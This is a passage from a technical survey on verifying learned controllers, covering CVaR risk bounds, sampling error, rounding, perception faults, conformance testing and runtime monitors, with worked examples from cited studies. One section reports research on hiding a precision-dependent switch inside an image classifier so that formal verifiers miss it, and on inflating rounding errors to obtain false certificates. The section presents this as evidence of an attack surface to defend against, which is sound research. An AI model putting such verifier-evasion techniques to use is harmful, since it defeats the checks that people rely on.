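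Chapman, Fauß and Smith solve the problem exactly by fixing the threshold s first. With s fixed, E[max(Z − s, 0)] is an ordinary average, and the only missing information is the highest g so far. They add this running maximum, z, to the state:

J_N(x, z) = max( max(g(x), z) − s, 0 )

J_k(x, z) = min over u of E[ J_{k+1}( f(x, u, w), max(g(x), z) ) ]

The researchers repeat this for many values of s and take the smallest value of s + J_0/α. The same functions J can be used for every α. For four designs of a stormwater system with two state variables, the calculation took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores, although they did little to make it efficient.

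A fixed learned controller makes the problem easier because it has no action left to optimise. It does not even need the running maximum, since

E[max(Z − s, 0)] = the area under P(Z > y) for y above s

Running the recursion for violation probability at a range of depths is therefore enough to compute CVaR. Upper bounds on those probabilities give an upper bound on CVaR, but if they are loose, the bound on CVaR is loose too. In the example, the backward sets bound P(Z > y) by 0.2 − 2y. With s = 0.075, this limits CVaR at 5% to 0.0875. The true CVaR is 0.0056, and the worst case is 0.1.

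### A bound from a sum of exponentials

Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues avoid the extra state variable with an upper bound. For a run with time points 0 to T, any control rule and any γ of at least 1,

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (1/γ)·log( (1/α)·E[ e^(γ·g(x0)) + … + e^(γ·g(xT)) ] )

The proof has three steps, and each can add slack:

1. The largest of several numbers is at most (1/γ) times the log of the sum of their exponentials. This adds at most log(T + 1)/γ.
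2. The CVaR of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the CVaR, because the logarithm curves downward.
3. For a quantity that is never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, which follows from setting s = 0 in the definition. This step is loose when runs outside the worst fraction contribute much of the mean.

What remains is the average of a sum over time, and dynamic programming handles that on the original state. For a learned controller, the recursion is

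S_T(x) = e^(γ·g(x))

S_k(x) = e^(γ·g(x)) + E[ S_{k+1}( f(x, u(x), w) ) ]

Since α appears only outside the average, one calculation covers every α.

A run in which g never changes shows how large the slack can be. The true CVaR is then g, and the bound is g + log((T + 1)/α)/γ. The temperature experiment below uses 13 time points, γ = 14 and α = 5%, so the excess is log(260)/14, or about 0.40 °C. The first step contributes 0.18 °C and the third 0.21 °C. The safe band is only 1 °C wide, so a constant temperature has a bound below 0 only if it lies in the middle 0.2 °C of the band.

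A larger γ reduces this excess but gives more weight to the deepest violations, and the bound eventually approaches the worst case. In the one-step example with α = 1%, γ = 14 gives a bound of 0.17, which is above the worst case of 0.1 and therefore useless. The best γ is around 50 and gives a bound of 0.049, compared with a true CVaR of 0.028.

### The temperature and stormwater experiments

In the temperature model, a thermostat should keep a thermal mass between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, divided into 12 five-minute steps. A random disturbance raises or lowers the temperature by up to 0.5 °C per step. Given the model's parameters, the controller can shift the temperature by only about 0.2 °C per step, so no control rule can guarantee that it stays in this range.

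Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues computed the control rule that minimises the exponential sum for each γ from 3 to 20. They simulated 100,000 runs from each starting temperature and estimated CVaR directly, for five values of α from 0.1% to 99% and three disturbance distributions with different skews. The bound was above the simulated estimate, as the theorem requires. No single γ gave the tightest bound for every starting temperature, α and distribution. They chose γ = 14 because it worked well for small α.

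The stormwater model has two tanks joined by an automated valve, with water-level limits of 3.5 and 5 feet and random runoff over two hours. The researchers used γ = 22. The table shows how many starting states the bound certified, out of those that were safe according to the CVaR estimates.

| Permitted CVaR, r | α = 99% | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.5% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ft | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 72.5% |
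| 1 ft | 82.9% | 84.2% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.5 ft | 84.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

The bound thus misses between a sixth and a third of the safe starts. It would do much worse for small overflows. The loss is never negative, so with 25 time points and α = 5% the bound cannot fall below log(500)/22, or 0.28 feet, even if the tanks never overflow. An engineer with a tolerance of 0.2 feet could not certify any start as safe with this γ.

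Chapman, Fauß and Smith compared the bound with their exact method on a similar pair of tanks, using γ = 20. They measured how much three changes to the design would enlarge the risk-sensitive safe set. The results below are for r = 1 foot and α = 5%.

| Change to the design | Exact method | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the valve with a two-way pump | +210% | +360% |
| Make the second tank 20% larger | +71% | +130% |
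| Add a storm-sewer outlet to the first tank | +6.8% | +5.9% |

The bound ranked the changes correctly but greatly overestimated the two larger improvements. Evaluating each design with the bound took about ten minutes on a laptop. The paper suggests using the bound to screen many designs and the exact method only for the few most promising.

All these studies search for the best control rule, so a learned controller's safe set may be smaller than theirs, as with the value function.

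### Applications to neural controllers

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply CVaR to fixed neural controllers by sampling runs. Their test systems are a small racing car in a hallway and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They train several controllers for each by reinforcement learning and use the risk estimates to choose among them. (Their definition labels the worst 5% as level 95%, so figures from different papers need care.)

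They also account for differences between the model and the real system. If g measures distance in the state space, and the real trajectory always stays within Δ of the modelled one under the same disturbances, the real CVaR is at most Δ higher than the modelled one. In the one-step example, a Δ of 0.02 would raise the CVaR at 1% from 0.028 to at most 0.048. If one controller's CVaR in the model is lower than another's by at least 2Δ, it is also no higher on the real system. The main weakness is that Δ can grow quickly with the length of the run, because the general formula for it compounds the model's sensitivities at each step.

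Kishida's more recent *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) drops the assumption that the distribution is known. It uses the largest CVaR over all distributions with a given mean and covariance. The closed-loop test covers one time step of a linear system with two state variables, controlled by a network with three hidden ReLU neurons. The method computes an ellipse for the next state. Some samples from a heavy-tailed distribution fell outside it, which the CVaR condition permits because it limits an average over the tail. The ellipses were identical to those from an earlier method based on probability alone. Kishida sees the new method's advantage as its ability to handle other shapes, such as polytopes.

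A mean and covariance reveal little about a tail. For a single quantity, the largest possible CVaR is

mean + standard deviation · √((1 − α)/α)

In the one-step example, x1 has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.375. At α = 1%, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.98 on the average violation in the worst 1% of runs, although the largest possible violation is 0.1. The bound is loose because the formula uses only the mean and covariance, which are consistent with a distribution in which 1% of runs violate the constraint by 2.98. The range of the disturbance rules out such a distribution.

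### How few runs inform the tail

A CVaR estimate uses only a small part of the data. In 10,000 runs, the worst 1% is 100 runs and the worst 0.1% is ten. The temperature experiment used 100,000 runs per start, which left 100 for the smallest α.

Cleaveland and colleagues use an upper bound that allows for an unlucky sample. It requires a known largest possible loss, b. Sort the N observed losses from Y_1 to Y_N, and set Y_{N+1} = b. With confidence 1 − β, CVaR is at most

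b − (1/α)·Σ (Y_{i+1} − Y_i)·max(0, i/N − e − (1 − α)), where e = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

and the sum runs from i = 1 to N. If e is at least α, every term is 0 and the bound is simply b, whatever the runs looked like. At 95% confidence, the data start to matter only above about 600 runs for α = 5%, 15,000 for 1% and 1.5 million for 0.1%.

For the one-step example with α = 1% and b = 0.1, typical samples would give these bounds on the true value of 0.028:

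| Runs | Upper bound on CVaR |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.040 |

Reachability analysis can supply b, but an imprecise b loosens the bound. With b = 0.6, the depth from plain interval arithmetic, a million runs would give a bound of 0.101, slightly larger than the true worst case.

### Who should choose α and r

The permitted depth r has to come from the physical system. Choosing α means deciding how much rare harm to accept, which is easier to discuss as a frequency. If a system makes 1,000 runs a year, the worst 1% is about ten runs and the worst 0.1% is one.

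The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Controller B above exceeds its limit by 0.5 in 1% of runs. If a controller C exceeds it by 0.1 in 10% of runs, B has the higher CVaR when α is below 5% and C has the higher CVaR when α is above 5%. At exactly 5%, both have a CVaR of 0.1. A developer who picked α after seeing the results could make either controller look better, so the operator or regulator should fix both numbers beforehand.

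Regulators often require a stormwater design to keep its outflow below a threshold in one standard simulated storm. Chapman, Fauß and Smith propose reporting CVaR for several values of α alongside that test. The amount of data limits how small α can usefully be. Kishida advises allowing for the size of the dataset and errors in the estimated mean and covariance, then checking the CVaR on data not used in the analysis.

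## Violations that verification misses

A sound proof shows that a model of the closed loop stays within its limit, but the real system may differ from the model. Suppose the worst state in the model is a distance m inside the limit, and the real state can end up a distance e further out than the model predicts. The real system can exceed the limit only if e is greater than m, and then by at most e − m.

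Verification is most likely to miss mild violations, because any error larger than the margin can cause one. A deep violation requires a large error, which an engineer is more likely to notice in testing. Margins can also be very small. In one run, a learned controller came within 0.00028 of its constraint boundary.

### Disturbances outside the assumed range

Suppose an engineer assumes that the disturbance in the one-step example lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The largest x1 is then 0.5·1 + 0.5 = 1, which is at the limit and counts as safe. The proof is correct for that model, but if the real disturbance reaches 0.6, the deepest violation is 0.1 and 0.83% of runs break the limit.

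The error can build up over a longer run. Under the assumed disturbance, a state of at most 1 always leads to another state of at most 1, so the proof covers runs of any length. Under the real disturbance, the highest possible state is 1.1 after one step and 1.15 after two, and it approaches 1.2. The controller halves the old error at each step while the disturbance adds another 0.1, so the total error approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the controller removed only a tenth of the state at each step, the same extra 0.1 per step would build up to an error of 1.

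Huang and colleagues point out that engineers choose such ranges from data or by judgement, and that the guarantee holds only if the range covers every disturbance that occurs.

Verification can also miss violations when the physics model or the specification is wrong. The highway-driving proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* revealed inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator used to train the network.

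### Peaks between samples

A digital controller measures the state every h seconds and holds its action in between. If the analysis checks the constraint only at those instants, it can miss a violation that begins and ends between two of them.

Let y be the distance by which a vehicle is past its position limit. Suppose y is 0 at two consecutive samples, and the vehicle has a constant acceleration a back towards the safe side. Then

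y(t) = ½·a·t·(h − t)

which is largest halfway between the samples, at t = h/2, where it equals a·h²/8. No motion with an acceleration of at most a can do worse. To rise above this curve and still be back at the limit by the next sample, y would have to bend downward more sharply than the curve does, which takes a larger acceleration.

| Acceleration | Hidden peak, h = 0.1 s | Hidden peak, h = 0.5 s |
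|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (gentle braking) | 0.25 cm | 6.25 cm |
| 8 m/s² (hard braking) | 1 cm | 25 cm |

The peak grows with the square of the control period, so one cycle that takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 quadruples it. Such delays are easy to overlook. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, found that more than 70% of the controllers implement well-established control laws, but that the code does not handle timing and discretisation systematically. Many of the programs implicitly assume ideal execution.

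Some tools, such as JuliaReach, avoid missing peaks between samples by computing sets that cover whole intervals of time. Another option is to bound what can happen between samples, as *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) does for barrier certificates. It bounds how far the certificate's rate of change along the continuous path can exceed the rate calculated from the samples.

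Shortening the control period reduces the peak violation but makes safety harder to prove. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that a higher control frequency usually improves control but shrinks the region where existing methods can guarantee safety, because over-approximation errors build up over more steps.

### Simplified versions of the loop

Many tools need a discrete-time model. The competition's benchmarks describe continuous motion, and Sasaki and colleagues give the forward Euler formula for converting them:

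x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·h

The Euler model treats the rate of change as constant throughout each step. A car that accelerates from rest at 8 m/s² for two seconds travels 16 metres, but the model gives 15.2 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 12 metres with steps of 0.5 seconds. An analysis of the model would therefore miss a collision with an obstacle 15.5 metres ahead. When the car brakes, the model overestimates the stopping distance.

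In this example the final error is proportional to the step size. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for the quantities it computes, and separates this numerical error from the effect of holding an action between samples. The real system holds its actions, so a model should include that effect. immrax models the action as continuously updated, so its competition results apply to a different control loop from the real one.

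Because the networks are the same in every column, comparing those results with the results for the Euler versions that Akinwande and colleagues analysed shows how much the choice of model matters.

| Property | Continuous motion, held action | Euler model | Continuous motion, continuous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | holds | fails | fails |
| Cart with rotating weight, reach goal (two controllers) | holds | fails | holds |

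The cart's Euler model uses ten steps of h = 0.5 seconds, which is coarse for a cart on a spring. The spring is undamped, so the cart should oscillate with a constant amplitude, but each Euler step multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + h²). Without the controller and the rotating weight, the amplitude would triple over the ten steps. This growth probably explains why the Euler version misses the goal.

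In these cases the simplified models produced false alarms but no missed violations, because CORA also proved every property that CLIPPER had proved for the Euler model, this time with continuous motion and a held action. The accelerating car shows that a simplified model can miss violations.

### Rounding and deployment

Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this rounding can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard changed the brightness of an image until a verifier only just certified the network's classification of it. Then they found the nearby image closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the network's answer. The five software implementations they tested had different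 rounding errors, so each needed its own images.

The result of a floating-point calculation can depend on the order of operations as well as the precision. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide a switch inside an image classifier, which was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed this switch and a second one that depended on the order of addition, although none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered the second switch.

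Those networks were sabotaged, so they show what an attacker could do. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured the effect on ordinary networks by looking for pairs of images that a network classifies differently even though a formally verified certifier had guaranteed the same answer for both.

| Number format | Distance between the two images |
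|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image at the distances people normally certify for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. He then added a bias of a million to each neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely.

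For a controller with a continuous output, rounding is usually the smallest of the errors in this section. Even 16-bit arithmetic would change x1 in the one-step example by less than 0.001. The risk is greater when a network chooses from a list of advisories, as in aircraft collision avoidance. If two advisories have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change the command from "climb" to "descend".

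Rounding can also cause false alarms. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that a counterexample from a real-number verifier may not exist in the running network, as has happened on some competition benchmarks. The paper calls the difference between the verified and the running network the *implementation gap*. It also warns that converting networks to ONNX, a common exchange format, is still largely manual and unverified. A conversion mistake can cause a far larger error than rounding. In the competition's car model, for example, the software must subtract 20 from each network output to get the command. If the code left out this step, each command would be too high by 20 and the proof would not apply to the running system.

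A verifier can account for rounding without much extra computation. Murray bounds the rounding error separately and requires each certificate's margin to be at least as large as that bound. His check takes milliseconds per image and rejects few good certificates. It rejects more on one set of colour images, but measuring the network's errors in advance recovers most of them. For control code, *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) calculates rounding errors for both the state and the action, and adjusts the ellipse that must contain the state to allow for them.

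### What the controller sees

A proof may assume that the controller knows its state exactly, even though the controller works from camera images or lidar. If the range of the perception error is known, an analysis can account for it, as the Hamilton–Jacobi method of Lin and colleagues does. But a single range that covers every state may have to be very wide, because perception is often much worse in some states than in others.

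Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give each region of the state space its own error range. Their method works as follows:

1. Record runs of the real perception network and controller, with the true state and the estimate at each step.
2. Divide the states into regions. A search algorithm places the boundaries so that the ranges are narrow where the system spends most time, especially early in the run.
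3. For each region, take the largest error in each run while the system was there, and use conformal prediction to set the range.
4. Compute reachable sets, applying the range for whichever region the state is in.

The method keeps the total miss rate at 5% by dividing that 5% among the regions. With seven regions and 1,500 calibration runs, each range must extend to the tenth-largest error, whereas a single region's range would only need to extend to the 75th-largest. Adding regions therefore helps only if the errors differ enough from region to region.

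The researchers tested this on a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the true speed. The table gives the size of the largest reachable set over 90 steps, with a target of containing 95% of runs.

| Perception error range | Largest set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
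| One for each time step (earlier method) | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| One for each of three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| One for each of seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

Using seven regions halved the size of the set compared with the earlier method but took five times as long, because a set that overlaps several regions needs a separate analysis for each one. The guarantee also depends on new images having the same kinds of errors as the recorded ones.

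### A verified racing car on real hardware

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around the corners of a hallway using lidar alone. Verification meant proving that, from any start in a strip 20 centimetres wide, the car would not come within 0.3 metres of a wall for seven seconds. A real scan has 1,081 rays, but the verification tool, Verisig, could handle only about 40. The hardware tests used 12 controllers with 21 rays each, seven of which Verisig had verified. The tool had run out of time on four others and crashed while checking the last.

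The hallway matched the model's dimensions, but it also had reflective surfaces. When a surface deflects a ray, the sensor detects nothing in that direction. The team trained the controllers with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
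|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, about 91% of runs were safe, and lidar faults caused the remaining crashes. The unverified controllers did just as well as the verified ones, so these results support the conclusion that the model was fairly accurate, but not Ivanov and colleagues' broader conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions. With the surfaces exposed, safety depended far more on the training algorithm than on whether the controller had been verified, and one verified controller crashed in all ten runs.

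Verisig had to divide the starting strip into cells 0.2 centimetres wide to verify the two DDPG controllers, while 0.5 centimetres was enough for the five TD3 controllers. The researchers suggest that needing smaller cells is a sign of a less robust controller. Simulations that removed five random rays near the corner were consistent with this. One of the verified DDPG controllers was safe in 24% of those runs, compared with 75% for one of the verified TD3 controllers.

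These crashes were not mild violations. A missing ray can make a wall one metre away look at least five metres away, so perception errors can be much larger than the other errors in this section. The experiment also could not measure how often mild violations occurred, because the team counted any run without a crash as safe, while the proof required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. A run that passed 10 centimetres from a wall would have violated the verified property and still counted as a success.

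### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is to prove a stricter limit than the real one. In the one-step example, an engineer who assumes disturbances of at most 0.5 but wants to allow for an error of 0.1 can require x1 to be at most 0.9. Then 0.5·x0 + 0.5 ≤ 0.9, so x0 can be at most 0.8. The margin rules out a fifth of the starting states, exactly those from which the real system can break its limit.

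Over longer runs the error grows to 0.2, so the stricter limit would have to be 0.8. No permitted starting state is guaranteed to stay within this limit, because the assumed disturbance alone can push the state above 0.8 within three steps. The engineer would need a stronger controller or a higher limit.

A margin that accounts for sampling can be much larger than necessary if it uses little information about the system. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where a controller that is safe in continuous time breaks the constraint when it acts only at intervals. Its remedy is for the controller to react as soon as the largest possible change in one step could take the state to the limit. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) uses a margin of 2·k·M·h to cover the error of a straight-line approximation over one step,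 where M is the state's maximum rate of change, h is the step length, and k bounds how much the safety function changes per unit change in the state. With k = 1, M = 10 and h = 0.1, the first margin could be as large as 1 and the second would be 2. For an acceleration of 8, the peak hidden between samples is only 0.01, but calculating it requires a bound on the acceleration.

Margins can also allow for a learned controller's own errors. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) first makes the original controller robust to any action error up to a chosen limit, then certifies that the network's error stays within that limit, which preserves the original guarantee. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) combines an allowance for the Euler approximation with one for the error of a learned model of the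 physics. Adding allowances is safe but pessimistic, since the worst errors rarely happen together.

### Conformance testing

An engineer has to know how wrong the model is to choose a margin. *Conformance testing* compares the model with measurements of the real system. A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable set at each time contains everything the real system can do at that time. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

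If a measurement falls outside the reachable set, the engineer increases the model's uncertainty until the set contains it. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds bounded unknown terms to a model that has no uncertainty, then finds the ranges for those terms that give the smallest reachable sets containing all the measurements. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the idea to tasks in which the physics changes when a robot touches an object, and also adjusts the model's other parameters.

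In the one-step example, an engineer can compute the disturbance in each run as w = x1 − 0.5·x0. An engineer who had assumed a range of ±0.5 would have a 95% chance of seeing a disturbance outside it within 17 runs, but would need 358 runs for the same chance of seeing an actual violation. Comparing the model with the data can therefore reveal a problem long before the system breaks its limit.

The calibrated range is still slightly too small. If the engineer sets the upper end to the largest disturbance measured so far, the average results are:

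| Measured runs | Upper end of the range for w | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.491 | safe, margin of 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.588 | violation 0.088 deep |
| 1,000 | 0.599 | violation 0.099 deep |

Individual samples vary around these averages. With ten runs, the calibrated model leads to a false proof of safety about 42% of the time. With 100 runs, it almost always reveals the violation but underestimates its depth by 0.012 on average. If the limit were 1.09 instead of 1, that shortfall would be enough to hide a violation 0.01 deep. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that conformance can be checked only for the available samples, not proved in general. Fresh runs can show how often the system leaves the calibrated sets, but like any sample, they can miss some behavior.

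Bad data can make the sets much too large. A single faulty reading that makes w look like 1.1 would raise the reported violation to 0.6, six times the true maximum. Discarding the reading would fix this, but the engineer must be sure it was a sensor fault and not a rare gust.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes reachset conformance from the stricter *trace conformance*, which requires a single run of the model to match the measurements at every step. A model that is only reachset-conformant can understate how long a violation lasts. Suppose each run of the model can be outside the limit at step 1 or step 2, but never both, while the real system is sometimes outside at both. The reachable sets contain every measurement, so the model is reachset-conformant, but its longest violation lasts one step and the real system's lasts two.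 Trace conformance would rule out this model.

For the racing car, a conformant model would have to include the missing lidar rays. Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce those faults in simulation, but they could not train a controller robust to them. If the model had included the faults, the controller that crashed in all ten runs would have failed verification before the car was driven in the hallway.

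## Runtime monitors compared with reachability

Before the system runs, an offline analysis covers every run that its model allows, whereas a runtime monitor checks only the runs that happen. But the monitor's measurements come from the real system, so they reflect gusts, friction and delays that the model may leave out.

| Monitor | Input | Computation | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | latest measurement | compare g with 0 | a violation is happening |
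| Short-horizon reachability | current state, model of the closed loop | forward reachable sets for the next few steps | a violation is possible soon |
| Learned predictor | current state or recent measurements | one pass through a trained classifier | a violation is probably possible soon |
| Certificate check | visited states, a function meant to prove safety | test the conditions that make the proof valid | the proof may not hold here |

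### A threshold on the measured state

A threshold monitor calculates g from the latest measurement and raises an alarm when g is positive. It needs no model and hardly any computing time. The alarm comes too late to prevent the violation, but it can help limit the violation's depth or duration.

Sensor noise can make a monitor miss violations and raise false alarms. Suppose the sensor in the one-step example adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to x1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the reading is above 1. When x1 is 1.02, a violation 0.02 deep, the monitor misses it about 25% of the time. When x1 is 0.98, the monitor raises a false alarm about 25% of the time. At a depth of 0.08 it misses only 0.4% of violations, so the violations it misses because of noise are mostly mild ones.

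An engineer can catch more violations by lowering the alarm level. The table covers all runs of the example, 0.83% of which break the limit.

| Alarm level | Runs with an alarm | Violations flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% | 81% | 74% |
| 0.97 | 1.48% | 96% | 54% |
| 0.94 | 2.21% | 99.5% | 38% |

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no alarm level catches every violation. A known bound on the error removes this problem. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a simulated five-joint robot arm that must stay out of a forbidden region. The monitor keeps a zonotope of all the joint angles consistent with the measurements and their error bounds. It raises an alarm if any of these angles would put the arm in the forbidden region, so it misses no violation at the measured times as long as the error bounds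 are correct.

Each new measurement makes the zonotope more complicated, and simplifying it to save memory also enlarges it, which causes false alarms. Krsmanović and colleagues choose the simplification method at each step. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, this gave significantly fewer false alarms than using one method throughout. In the one-step example, the error is at most 0.03, so the monitor must raise an alarm at every reading above 0.97. It misses no violations, and 58% of its alarms are correct if all errors within the bound are equally likely.

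A threshold can also apply to a predicted value, which gives some warning. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated a test manoeuvre in an aircraft whose exact parameters the pilot does not know. The sideways acceleration has to stay below 0.5 g, and the pilot needs a warning 0.25 seconds ahead. They calibrated several monitors to the same permitted miss rate on 50 unsafe runs, then tested them on 500 new runs.

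A threshold on the acceleration predicted for 0.25 seconds later raised fewer false alarms than a threshold on the current acceleration. The prediction was a linear function of the last three measurements. A learned classifier also beat the threshold on the current acceleration, but did not beat the one on the predicted acceleration. The classifier would be more useful where nobody can write the limit as a simple formula. With 50 unsafe runs, the smallest miss rate that the calibration can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

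### Reachability from the current state

A reachability monitor runs a short forward analysis whenever a new measurement arrives. It starts from one state instead of a set of starting states, so the sets it computes are much tighter. In the one-step example, plain interval arithmetic over all starting states overestimated the largest x1 by 0.5. When x0 is known to be between 0.67 and 0.73, the same arithmetic overestimates it by only 0.03.

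In *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested such a monitor on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. A network with two layers of 64 neurons had learned from 100 obstacle-free demonstrations to steer the robot through a left turn. The researchers then put obstacles of random size in its path. Every 0.2 seconds, a set-propagation tool called POLAR-Express computed where the network could take the robot over the next ten steps. If the computed set touched an obstacle, a conventional avoidance controller took over until a new analysis showed that the network's path was clear.

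| Steps ahead | Time on the avoidance controller | Share of the journey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.0 s | 27.0% |
| 15 | 22.4 s | 27.9% |
| 20 | 25.2 s | 30.6% |
| 30 | 29.0 s | 32.5% |

Looking further ahead gives an earlier warning, but the analysis takes longer and more over-approximation error builds up, so the robot switches sooner than it needs to. With 15 steps, an analysis took 0.26 seconds, longer than the interval between checks. With 10 steps, the tool finished in time only if its polynomials had degree 3 or less.

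The robot got past the obstacles in the scenarios Yang and colleagues describe, but they give no rate of missed violations or false alarms. They also assume that the avoidance controller is always safe. Each analysis starts from a single estimated position, so an error in that estimate could cause the analysis to miss a collision.

### How many alarms precede a violation

A monitor can compute reachability perfectly and still raise mostly false alarms. In the one-step example, a worst-case monitor fires when x0 exceeds 0.8, which happens on 20% of runs. It catches every violation, but only 0.83% of runs break the limit, so about 1 alarm in 24 precedes a violation. If the engineer wants warnings only of violations deeper than 0.05, the monitor fires when x0 exceeds 0.9, which happens on 10% of runs, and about 1 alarm in 48 precedes such a violation.

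An engineer who knows the distribution of w can reduce the alarms by having the monitor fire only when the chance of a violation is above, say, 5%. It then fires for starts above 0.92, on 8% of runs, and about 1 alarm in 15 precedes a violation. However, it misses the 36% of violations that begin from lower-risk starts.

No monitor that measures only x0 can do much better, because the outcome depends on a disturbance that has not happened yet. Even from x0 = 1, the chance of a violation is 8.3%, so on average at most 1 alarm in 12 can be followed by a violation. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Running a cooler slightly harder 23 times unnecessarily may do little harm, but 23 unnecessary emergency stops could make a system unusable.

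### A learned predictor of reachability

Full reachability analysis is often too slow to run during operation. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, used a solver that took about 0.9 seconds per state for a cruise controller and 2.4 seconds for a system of three water tanks. They therefore did the slow work in advance. They determined for 20,000 sampled states whether an unsafe state was reachable within a time limit, and trained a small network to predict the answer. (A helicopter model with 29 state variables needed 100,000 samples.)

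A separate classifier uses the uncertainty of each prediction to reject those that are likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system has to do something else, such as switch to a safe mode or run the full analysis.

The researchers tested the method on six systems, with 10,000 new states for each. In the better of their two versions, the predictions were right for 99.68% of states on average, and the second classifier rejected 99.5% of the wrong ones. It rejected about 5% of all predictions, many of them correct. Adding training states from the regions where the network was uncertain raised the accuracy to 99.82% and reduced the rejections to between 0.5% and 4.5%, depending on the system. Making a prediction and deciding whether to trust it took between 1.4 and 31 milliseconds across all the versions they tried.

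These accuracies measure agreement with a reachability analysis, not how often an alarm precedes a violation. In the one-step example, a predictor with 100% accuracy would fire for every start above 0.8, and 23 of every 24 alarms would be false. Accuracy at predicting violations can also be high just because violations are rare. In the same example, a monitor that never fires is right in about 99.17% of runs.

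The direction of an error matters too. If a learned predictor puts the boundary at 0.85 instead of 0.8, it misclassifies 5% of starts and misses 1 violation in 16. It misses so few because violations are least likely just above 0.8. If the predictor puts the boundary at 0.75, it also misclassifies 5% of starts but misses no violations, and about 1 alarm in 30 precedes a violation.

The 2021 method needs the full state, but the later *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) predicts from a sequence of past measurements. The prediction can be "reachable", "unreachable" or both, and it includes the correct answer with a chosen probability. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes a complementary approach by Yel and colleagues, who apply a network verifier to the monitor to find the inputs where the monitor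 might miss a violation.

### Checking a safety certificate

A certificate is a function B whose values prove that a system is safe, provided B meets certain conditions everywhere. In one common form, B is at least 0 at every permitted start and negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least 0, it must also satisfy

rate of change of B + B ≥ 0

B can therefore fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches 0, and a run that starts with B at or above 0 never reaches an unsafe state. If B is a neural network, proving these conditions for every state can take too long. A monitor checks them only at the states the system visits.

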